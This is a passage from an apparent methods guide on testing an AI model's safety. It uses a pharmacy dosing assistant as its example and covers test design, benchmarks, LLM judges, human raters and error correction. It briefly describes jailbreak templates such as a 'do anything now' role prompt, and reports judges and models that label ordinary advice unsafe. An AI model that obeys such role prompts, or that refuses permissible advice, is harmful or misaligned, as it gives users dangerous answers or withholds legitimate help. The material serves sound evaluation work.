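| Parent | Gives the child's age and asks for the dose | Says only "my little one" | Gives the age, discusses other products, then asks about the dose |
| Grandparent writing in Spanish | Names the syrup and the child's age | Misspells the syrup's name | Says a doctor once allowed "a bit more" |
| Teenager looking after a brother | Asks how much a seven-year-old can have | Describes him as "small for his age" | Insists that the last dose did nothing and asks to double it |

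Goh and colleagues advise testing a single risk with each prompt, so that a failure points to a particular problem. They also advise avoiding ambiguous wording, such as a question about how to "beat someone", which might be about a game. They wrote prompts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, because collections in standard English would miss the way many local people type.

A grid grows quickly with each new dimension. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, combined three applications with three kinds of harm and generated 100 opening requests for each pair, 900 in all. It also used 32 simulated user personalities. Trying every opening with every personality would have taken 28,800 conversations per model, so the team spread the personalities evenly over the 900 openings. Testing seven models this way produced 6,300 conversations, capped at five to seven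 turns.

Harm increased steadily as the conversations went on. Some increase is expected, because the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if any turn was, and longer conversations have more chances to include a harmful turn. The models are also old, but the result is still a good reason to include long conversations among the harder cases.

The overall score on a grid depends on how many cases the team puts in each cell. Take the earlier illustration in which 2% of conversations concern children's medicines, a quarter of those are unsafe, and no others are. If half the test cases were about children, about 12.5% of the set would fail, although the rate among customers is 0.5%. The team can correct for this by weighting each cell:

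estimated overall rate = sum over cells of (share of real conversations × failure rate in the cell)

Here that gives 0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The correction works only if the invented cases in each cell are about as difficult as the real ones, and a team seldom knows whether they are. It is safer to report the cells separately and use the grid to compare versions of the assistant.

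### Unseen cases and regression tests

Developers who can read the test cases will adjust the system until those cases pass. The team should therefore hide some cases, perhaps 80 of its 240, from the people who edit the assistant. If only 2 of the 160 visible cases fail after a month of changes to the instructions, but 12 of the 80 hidden ones do, the changes have probably fixed particular wordings without fixing the underlying fault. All rewordings of a question have to go in the same group, because developers who have seen one version have in effect seen the others.

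Once the team discusses a failure on an unseen case with the developers, that case no longer counts as unseen. The team should then write a replacement and move the old case to the regression tests, which check that fixed faults have not come back.

Every confirmed failure should go into the test set, whether it came from a red teamer, a customer's complaint or the grid. The team removes personal details, saves the whole conversation along with the rule it broke, and adds a few rewordings. It runs these tests several times after every change, because some failures appear only occasionally.

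The regression tests consist entirely of past failures, so their pass rate doesn't measure how often customers receive bad advice, and the team should report it separately. The tests also need updating, because an answer that used to pass may become a serious failure if the manufacturer changes the syrup's leaflet. New products bring new questions, too. One benchmark developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed pointed to the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test set might not cover.

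### What GovTech tested and found

Goh and colleagues applied most of these ideas to two chatbots that GovTech was preparing for public release. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts covering undesirable content, specialised advice and politics, then made 33,600 harder prompts by inserting the basic ones into attack templates. A well-known template of this type tells the model to play a character who can "do anything now".

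The two chatbots gave notably different responses because their configurations and purposes differed. An LLM judge was the most effective way to recognise refusals in both. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them before release, and that officials who had worried about attacks became more confident.

This supports the case for testing finished products, because testing the underlying models would have missed the effects of each chatbot's configuration. It is much weaker evidence for the value of the larger set. Goh and colleagues published no scores, so outsiders can't see whether the 33,600 prompts exposed anything that the 1,600 had not. The larger set also contains less information than its size suggests. If results within each group of 21 prompts had a correlation of 0.2, the set would be equivalent to about 6,700 independent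 cases. The researchers left multi-turn conversations and multilingual prompts for later work.

They also argue that a poor score doesn't have to rule out a release, since measures such as requiring a login can discourage attacks. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose main danger is abuse, but a login would not protect the pharmacy's customers, who can get dangerous dosage advice by asking an ordinary question.

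### Why a published benchmark is a poor substitute

Writing a standard and a few hundred cases takes weeks, whereas a team can download a published safety benchmark in minutes. In Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 of them suggests what the team would be getting:

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Use fixed, predefined data | 186 |
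| Test only risks that people already know well | 170 |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Test single messages rather than conversations | 143 |
| Base their definitions on an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 |

The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. The differences are large enough that small errors would not matter much.

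The pass-or-fail scoring is a serious drawback for the pharmacy because it would count 6 ml of syrup and 60 ml as the same mistake. Even among the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, only 14 include a principled reason for their levels.

A benchmark score also leaves out how often people make each kind of request, so similar scores can hide large differences in how often a model responds to harmful requests in real use. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, which refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so they estimated that the model would respond to hateful requests about six times as often. The calculation treats every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful and assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's.

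A public benchmark can still help a team choose a base model, as long as the leading models don't all score near the maximum, but it doesn't test whether the pharmacy chain's assistant reads the right leaflet.

### Testing the product that people use

A tester with a careful standard and a good set of questions can still get the wrong answer by testing the wrong version of the product. Many chatbots have both a consumer version and a developer interface (API), through which programs send prompts directly to the model. Testers like the API because it is fast, but it may lack some of the consumer version's safeguards.

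Questions about US elections are a good example because several groups have put them to AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study of seven AI products, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took popular questions word for word from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Giving both figures is helpful because which one matters more depends on the quality being measured.

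About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner's announcement leaves out how the researchers connected to each product, so readers can't judge whether those rates apply to the apps that voters use.

An earlier election test shows how much results can depend on whether testers use an API or a consumer product. In 2024, Meta complained in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that the reporters had tested a model meant for developers. The reporters then tried a handful of the questions on the consumer products. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Google's Gemini now gave stock replies that were not very informative but, unlike the answers from their APIs, were not inaccurate.

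Besides safeguards, web search can make a difference, since a model without it has no information about a deadline that changed after its training. Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts for its *election safeguards update* to check whether election questions made Claude start a search. An account's history might also matter, so States United's *AI and Elections* compared a private browsing session of Google's AI with an account that had a history of election-sceptic browsing. It also tested a free ChatGPT account. None of the three consistently directed voters to their state's official election website.

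In Gardner's study, the products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

The pharmacy team should therefore run its tests through the website's chat window, or through a connection with the same instructions, leaflets, filters and tools. If it wants the speed of a direct connection, it can first run 50 or so cases both ways and investigate any differences. The Singapore institute adds that the test environment must be isolated from live services so that, for example, a simulated customer can't order a real prescription.

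## Automated scoring and how often it is wrong

Suppose the pharmacy team runs each of its 240 test cases five times after every change to the assistant. A pharmacist who needs two minutes per answer would spend 40 hours reading the results. A program can score the answers in minutes, but it makes mistakes, and the team has to find out how many and what kind.

### Rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges

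The simplest automated metric is a rule that looks for particular words. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that answer spoken questions and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "avoid" and "It's important to note". This rule would wrongly count the pharmacy assistant's answer as a refusal if it told a parent to give 5 ml and avoid a second dose for six hours.

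Keyword rules can also miss unsafe answers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

Rules work well for exact requirements that a program can check in the text. For example, a rule could flag any single dose of the fever syrup above 10 ml, the most the leaflet allows anyone. It would catch 60 ml, but it would pass 10 ml for a seven-year-old, which is too much, unless it could also work out the child's age.

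A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Several companies publish ready-made safety classifiers, often called guard models, which are cheap to run. *SafeStart* (2026) gave Meta's Llama Guard 3 the user's request and the first 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) of the answer, and counted the answer as unsafe if the classifier's output began with "unsafe". The classifier therefore couldn't detect harmful text after the first 1,024 tokens.

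Classifiers suit large volumes of text that resembles their training examples. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes toxicity classifiers that relied too heavily on mentions of minority groups, so they flagged harmless remarks and overlooked subtle hate. Classifiers trained on older collections of harmful text also did poorly on real questions to chatbots. A general guard model is unlikely to have learned specialist details such as the maximum dose of a particular children's syrup.

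An LLM judge needs no labelled examples to get started, because the team describes the failure in words. It can apply a new rule as soon as it is written and take earlier messages into account, but it usually costs more per answer than a small classifier. The two categories overlap, since Llama Guard 3 is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

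The team first decides what to show the judge. For a dosing question, this should be the whole conversation and the leaflet, because otherwise the judge has to rely on what it learned about the medicine in training. A reference answer can help too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a summary of the unsafe answer to look for. On 100 examples, Claude's verdicts matched one annotator's 96% of the time and the other's 95% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time.

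The team then writes the judge's instructions. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes a typical short prompt for judging whether an answer complies with a harmful request. The judge should reply "yes" if the answer gives usable help and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. The pharmacy could not use this prompt unchanged, because the judge would never count a needless refusal as a failure. The team would replace it with its own dosing standard and the examples the pharmacists have already settled.

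The prompt also requires the judge to return a label and a reason in a fixed format that a program can read, but the judge sometimes fails to do this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, 5% of 6,920 verdicts came back empty, and the researchers counted them as "false", meaning the answer did not match the unsafe one. In a test of dosing advice, that choice would turn every unreadable verdict into a pass. Running the judge again or having a pharmacist read the answer would be safer.

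Some judges return a probability instead of a label, and the team chooses the cut-off. If a judge rates an answer 30% likely to be unsafe, the answer passes with a cut-off of 50% and fails with a cut-off of 20%. A lower cut-off catches more failures but raises more false alarms.

A team can also handle scores in the middle of the range separately. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities. They accepted its verdict when it was at least 93% confident either way and set the rest aside for a stronger judge. At that threshold, Jev still passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful (11.2%). Requiring 99% confidence reduced this to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge.

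### Hits, misses and false alarms

To describe a judge's errors, a team compares its verdicts with human labels and counts four outcomes. Here is an illustrative judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, applied to a month of the pharmacy's conversations:

| | Unsafe according to a pharmacist | Acceptable according to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 400 hits | 1,990 false alarms |
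| **Judge passes it** | 100 misses | 97,510 correct passes |

The judge agrees with the pharmacist in 97,910 of 100,000 conversations, or 97.9%. A program that passed every conversation without reading it would agree 99.5% of the time and miss all 500 unsafe ones. When failures are rare, overall agreement depends almost entirely on how the judge scores the acceptable conversations. If this judge missed all 500 unsafe conversations instead of 100, its agreement would fall only to 97.5%.

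Precision is low for the same reason. Only 400 of the 2,390 flags are correct, so five out of six conversations that reach the pharmacist are false alarms. Unless the team corrected for the judge's errors, it would also estimate the failure rate at 2.4%, almost five times the true rate.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

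A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The illustrative judge scores about 0.27, and the program that passes everything scores 0. Kappa therefore shows that the program is useless, but it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A team that cares more about one than the other also needs sensitivity and specificity.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example of misleading agreement. On most kinds of label, its LLM judge agreed with the author about as often as it would have by always giving the most common answer. The judge was also one of the three models under test, so it graded 18 of its own outputs.

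### Near chance on adversarial outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports some of the worst results for automated judges. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public collection and used established attack methods to get four open models to answer them. An automated judge screened the outputs, and people then used a five-point scale to label 6,642 of the outputs it had flagged. They rated 1,437 (22%) harmful, so nearly four in five of these flags were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.

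Four other judges then scored a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was little better, at 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another. Changing the cut-off did not solve the problem. On one model's outputs, a judge called JailJudge gave a harmful output a higher score than a harmless one only 48 to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges' scores did not help much either.

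However, the near-chance result applies to a difficult selection of outputs, because people labelled only those that the first judge had flagged. That judge had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the set, and similar judges were likely to make the same mistake. Most of the unlabelled outputs were refusals or irrelevant text, according to the researchers, and including them would probably have raised the accuracy considerably.

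Nobody checked the outputs that the first judge passed as safe, so the study also can't show how many harmful ones that judge missed.

The definition of harm may explain some of the disagreement. The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. A judge that counts only usable help as harmful would disagree with some of those labels even when it applied its own definition correctly. The judges were also small, specialised models, and one was built on Llama 2, which is now very old.

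The study is still strong evidence that false alarms can distort a test, especially one that samples many answers and stops at the first flag. If 22% of flags are correct, one flag is weak evidence of a failure. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. If the flags were independent, the chance that at least one of five is harmful would be about 71% (1 − 0.78⁵).

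### Two checks with opposite errors

Lin and colleagues used both their keyword list and an LLM judge, a small model that other researchers had trained on human verdicts. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge made three misses and 43 false alarms. In every false alarm, the tested model had refused and then added something harmless on the same topic, such as a safer alternative.

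Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, report errors mostly in the other direction, with the judge missing violations. They sent harmful requests in English and Hausa to three models, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and had two experts label 270 of the 1,440 answers. The judge missed 26 violations, which is 9.6% of all the answers checked. They report this as the false negative rate and interpret it as missing one violation in ten. But the reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 194 of the 270 answers were violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

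| | Lin and colleagues | Said and Sani |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 500 | 270 |
| Harmful according to people | 186 | about 194 |
| Misses | 3 | 26 |
| False alarms | 43 | 10 |
| Overall agreement | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Share of harmful answers missed | 1.6% | about 13% |
| Share of acceptable answers flagged | 13.7% | about 13% |

The two judges wrongly flagged almost the same share of acceptable answers. Lin and colleagues counted more false alarms because their sample had about four times as many acceptable answers. The judges differed mainly in how much harm they missed.

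Neither check would predict the same judge's precision at the pharmacy. Precision depends on how common failures are, so a figure from a test set full of harmful answers doesn't apply to ordinary use. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 81% of flags were correct. If their judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations, it would raise about 13,600 false alarms a month, and only 3.5% of its flags would be correct.

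Said and Sani also found signs that their Gemini judge favoured Gemini models. They had GPT-4o score 150 of the answers as a second judge. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers safe, but the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe.

### Advice is harder to judge than violence

Dosing advice is probably among the harder things to judge automatically. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess the same answers. The questions included 300 about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence and other overt harms.

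In English, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict on 92% of the answers about overt harms and 74% of those about advice. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two judges, was 0.60 for overt harms and −0.04 for advice, which is slightly worse than chance. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that it was unsuitable for a language model to give.

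These numbers measure consistency, because the study had no human labels to show which judge was right. A reading of some of the verdicts showed that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was better at noticing suitable content than at noticing omissions. It marked a Hindi translation of an answer unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. The pharmacy's rule against giving a dose without asking about age or stating the age it applies to also requires the judge to notice an omission, so the team should test that rule with particular care.

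The choice of judge can change a reported failure rate about tenfold. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used three commercial models to score 3,000 chatbot messages from mental health, companionship and coaching conversations. On the safety of advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 15.3% of the relevant messages as failures and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 1.5%. Gemini also scored messages from Google's models higher than the other two judges did, with an average of 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.16. The GPT and Claude judges scored messages from their own families slightly lower than the other judges did.

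Averaging the three scores would carry some of Gemini's leniency into the result. The judges agreed much more closely when asked to say yes or no to whether a conversation showed signs of a crisis, with an alpha of 0.80. The human ratings came from only one psychologist, who had helped design the scoring scale. The company behind the study also released its own judge, so it had an interest in showing that the others were unreliable.

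### When the team's definition differs from the judge's

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apply whatever standard is in their instructions. The judges first classified user requests under an ordinary safety policy, then under altered ones. One made any mention of self-harm acceptable and any sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe.

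On a set of 779 items in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no definition as with the ordinary one, which suggests they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

Most of the judges could follow an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe, so a general failure to understand instructions doesn't explain the result. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well. The pharmacy team could also try numbered categories, without mentioning safety, for its rule on needless refusals, since a judge trained to be cautious about medical advice may not mark a refusal as wrong.

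Judges were more likely to use new facts. On 194 English prompts that used recent slang or mentioned recent events, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. This supports including the leaflet in the judge's input, but the team should still check that the judge follows it.

### Results with newer models

Newer models have done well as judges in several checks. In *ScopeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 classified 200 replies as appropriate, evasive or harmful. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.78 between the two human labellers, and it was most reliable on harmful replies. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol matched three annotators on 90 to 93% of verdicts, but it was judging whether answers were factually complete, not whether they were safe.

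The same model did much worse on a small set of difficult safety cases. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from models the team was training. Ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of those ten.

Those ten cases are too few to give a reliable miss rate. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on such cases runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Another judge had already missed these cases, and people found them hard too. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.21 and did not both label any of Jev's confident misses harmful, so some of the "misses" may be reasonable disagreements.

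The result suggests that a second judge's errors are not independent of the first's. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed in the earlier check, whereas independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more useful where Jev was unsure. It wrongly flagged 25.8% of the harmless answers in that group, compared with 58.1% for the older GPT-4o mini.

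An older model can be a better judge than a newer one. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. None of these checks used GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 as a judge, so the newest models may do better or have the same weaknesses.

### Checking a judge on the job it will do

A judge can be very accurate on a well-defined task. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge, with detailed instructions for deciding whether an answer gave usable help with a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled 624 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged six of the 258 safe answers as harmful and missed three of the 366 harmful ones.

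Asking a judge narrow questions also helps. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as a judge for tasks such as deciding whether a model had changed its diagnosis after a clinician argued with it. Every judge reached at least 95% precision and 96% sensitivity when compared with a clinician's verdicts. The pharmacy team could ask a judge only to extract the patient's age and the recommended dose, then use an ordinary rule to compare them with the leaflet.

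Agents need a similar approach because their records can be very long. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), LLM judges agreed well with people on specific checks of coding agents, such as whether an agent had exhausted a computer's resources. The judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

A judge's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. The pharmacy team should check its judge on its own assistant's answers about doses, in the kinds of conversation it plans to test. If the test includes Spanish messages or customers who mention a second medicine late in the conversation, the check should include them too. Pharmacists also need to label some of the answers the judge passes, or the team can't count the bad answers the judge missed.

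The check needs enough unsafe answers to measure sensitivity. A random sample of 598 conversations would contain about three. Even if the judge caught all three, its true sensitivity could be as low as 37%, by the same 95% standard. If it caught 59 out of 59 unsafe answers, the team could conclude that it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar ones. The regression tests can supply some of the 59. The pharmacists can make others by changing the dose in a good answer, although such errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

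The team should repeat the check when the judge's model or instructions change. Repeating it can be cheap, because the human labels remain valid as long as the answers and the standard stay the same. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 items with a new version of Jev for $0.14 and found that 98.2 to 99.3% of the verdicts in each dataset were unchanged. A major change to the assistant takes more work to check, because its new answers may contain kinds of errors that the judge has not been tested on, so pharmacists have to label a fresh sample.

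## Human labels and how to combine them with automated scores

Every check of an automated judge depends on human labels, and people make mistakes and disagree. When failures are rare, even a small error rate among the labelers can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a pharmacist catches every unsafe conversation but also wrongly fails one acceptable conversation in 200. On a random sample of the pharmacy assistant's conversations, she would report a failure rate of about 1%, twice the true 0.5%. A second pharmacist can remove most of this error by rereading only the conversations that the first one failed.

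### Choosing, training and blinding the raters

For dosing advice, the raters should be pharmacists, ideally ones who didn't help write the assistant's instructions or the judge's prompt. At least two raters should label some of the same conversations to check whether they reach the same verdicts.

Raters start their training with the written standard and a batch of practice conversations, which they label alone before comparing verdicts. One session may not be enough. A developer of a mental health benchmark told Li and colleagues that he held several group discussions with his expert annotators and ran multiple rounds of annotation, and that it was extremely hard to find times when everyone could meet. During the real labelling, the raters should work separately, because otherwise the others may defer to a senior colleague.

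Raters also shouldn't see what the judge decided. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled text for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to score the model, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Hiding the verdict takes no extra work, so it's worth doing even for a pharmacist comparing a number with a leaflet, who is probably harder to sway.

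Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, checked whether films, toys and businesses that language models recommended appeared in a catalogue. The human labelling form displayed an LLM judge's verdict. A second round with the verdict hidden reproduced 94.9% of 59 labels, but the list of options had also changed, so the second round couldn't show whether seeing the verdict had influenced the labels.

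An early round had a related but worse problem, because the annotator chose among catalogue entries that one of the matching programs under test had retrieved. Entries the program had missed never appeared on the form, so it seemed to miss nothing, and Ravikumar discarded the labels. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if its raters read only flagged conversations. It is better to shuffle flagged and unflagged conversations together and remove the judge's verdicts and any sign of which version of the assistant wrote the answers.

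### Measuring agreement

Suppose two pharmacists label the same 200 conversations from the test set, with these illustrative results:

| | Second pharmacist: unsafe | Second pharmacist: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **First pharmacist: unsafe** | 32 | 8 |
| **First pharmacist: acceptable** | 12 | 148 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 conversations, or 90%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first pharmacist fails 20% of the conversations and the second fails 22%. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have failed 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of the conversations and both would have passed 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4%, for a total agreement of 66.8%. Cohen's kappa is therefore:

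κ = (0.900 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.70

With only 200 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.82.

Kappa doesn't show what the raters disagree about, so the team should also read the 20 conversations with split verdicts. If most of the disagreements are about whether the assistant asked for a child's age, the standard probably needs clearer wording. If the conversations contain wrong doses that the first pharmacist overlooked, she needs more training or more time. Looking at the failures separately also helps. Of the 52 conversations that at least one pharmacist failed, both failed only 32, or 62%, compared with 90% agreement across all conversations.

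Agreement between raters can vary a lot from one question to another about the same text. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from chatbots. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64) for a quality called "endorse". The pharmacy should therefore report agreement separately for each rule in its standard.

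Comparing an LLM judge with the average of several experts' scores can make the judge look better than the experts, because averaging smooths out individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than any one person. In the same study, two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of the two experts' scores, while the experts had a kappa of 0.40 with each other on "endorse". The researchers warn readers not to conclude that the judges did better than the experts. Comparing each judge with each expert separately would be fairer.

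An LLM judge can make the same mistake every time, so running it repeatedly is no substitute for a second human opinion. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested four LLM judges five times each on conversations about suicide risk. Each judge's ratings were highly consistent across runs, with coefficients from 0.92 to 0.98. Yet in the most common disagreement between GPT-4o and the clinicians, the clinicians rated a response as best practice and GPT-4o rated it as having high potential for harm.

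### Disagreement as error or as difference of view

Some of the benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed saw disagreement between raters as a "bug". One of them considered reliable labels necessary, though not sufficient, for a valid test, and had found poor agreement even in famous image benchmarks where the right answer is easy to check. Other developers saw disagreement as a "feature" that reflects real differences of view. One of them pointed out that the stereotypes people worry about in a Western context may differ elsewhere, and she wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of perspectives.

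A team that treats disagreement between raters as error will tighten the standard, have a third rater break ties, and give every case a single label. If the team instead treats disagreement as a difference of view, it will keep each rater's verdict, with labels such as "two of three raters failed this answer", and can report a separate failure rate for each group of raters. The usual methods for correcting an automated judge need one yes-or-no label per case, so a team that keeps every verdict would have to run them once for each group.

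The best evidence for the second view comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales. They first practised together for 90 minutes, and they didn't know which model had written which answer. Even so, their agreement was poor on every scale, with coefficients from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thinking, and least about ADHD.

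Interviews suggested that carelessness didn't cause the disagreement. The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a two out of five on this scale because the answers didn't say outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a two to 96% of the answers that this psychiatrist gave a four. Averaging those two scores would give a three, which represents neither opinion.

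Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging or adding raters can't resolve such differences. They are right about averaging, but a written rule could have settled many of these labels. If the standard required every answer to state that it came from an AI, both psychiatrists could apply it, including the one who thought it unnecessary. They would still disagree about whether the rule was needed, and whoever writes the standard would have to decide. It is much harder to write a rule for how directive a chatbot should be with someone who is suicidal. Three raters are also too few to show how opinion divides among psychiatrists in general.

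Most disagreements about dosing fit the first view, because the leaflet settles whether 10 ml is too much for a seven-year-old. The cautious half dose is closer to the second, because pharmacists may reasonably differ about whether it is a failure. The team could report the failure rate with and without such answers.

Leaving out disputed cases would be worse than either approach. Li and colleagues note that 94% of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review disclose uncertainty about their labels, and that developers often exclude borderline cases by requiring a minimum level of agreement. At the pharmacy, that would remove many of the vague, incomplete questions that the assistant is most likely to get wrong.

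### Correcting the judge's failure rate

Once a team has labels it trusts, it can use them to correct the judge's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 of the pharmacy's conversations, of which 50 are unsafe. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, it flags 45 of the unsafe conversations and 199 of the 9,950 acceptable ones. In total it flags 244 conversations, or 2.44%, although only 0.5% are unsafe.

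In general, the flags come from the same two sources:

flagged share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives:

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the pharmacy, that is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 ÷ 0.88 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their version treats a correct answer as the positive result, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to the formula above. Their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Their formula gives the share of answers that are correct, and subtracting it from 1 gives the failure rate.

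When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can make the corrected failure rate badly wrong. If the team uses 97.5% when the true specificity is 98%, it expects about 250 false alarms, more than the 244 flags it has, and the corrected rate is an impossible −0.07%. If it uses 98.5%, the corrected rate is 1.06%, about twice the true rate. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% gives a corrected rate of 0.56%.

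When Ravikumar applied the correction to four models' film recommendations, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Only three of the human-labelled titles were missing from the film catalogue, so the estimate of how well the judge recognised missing titles was very rough.

#### The confidence interval

The corrected rate is uncertain because the team has seen only a sample of conversations and because it has estimated the judge's errors from a limited number of labels. A simple form of the 95% margin of error is:

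margin = 1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/n + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × t(1 − t)/m₂] ÷ (s + t − 1)

Here f is the share of the n conversations that were flagged, r is the corrected failure rate, s is sensitivity measured on m₁ unsafe cases, and t is specificity measured on m₂ acceptable cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when there are few labels.

With 100 unsafe and 100 acceptable cases in the calibration set, the pharmacy's margin is about 3.1 percentage points, so the failure rate could be anything from zero to 3.6%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from specificity, because r² is tiny. Labelling 3,000 acceptable cases would narrow the margin to about 0.7 points but would take a pharmacist 100 hours.

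Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration cases. The interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as intended, while an interval around the judge's raw score almost never did.

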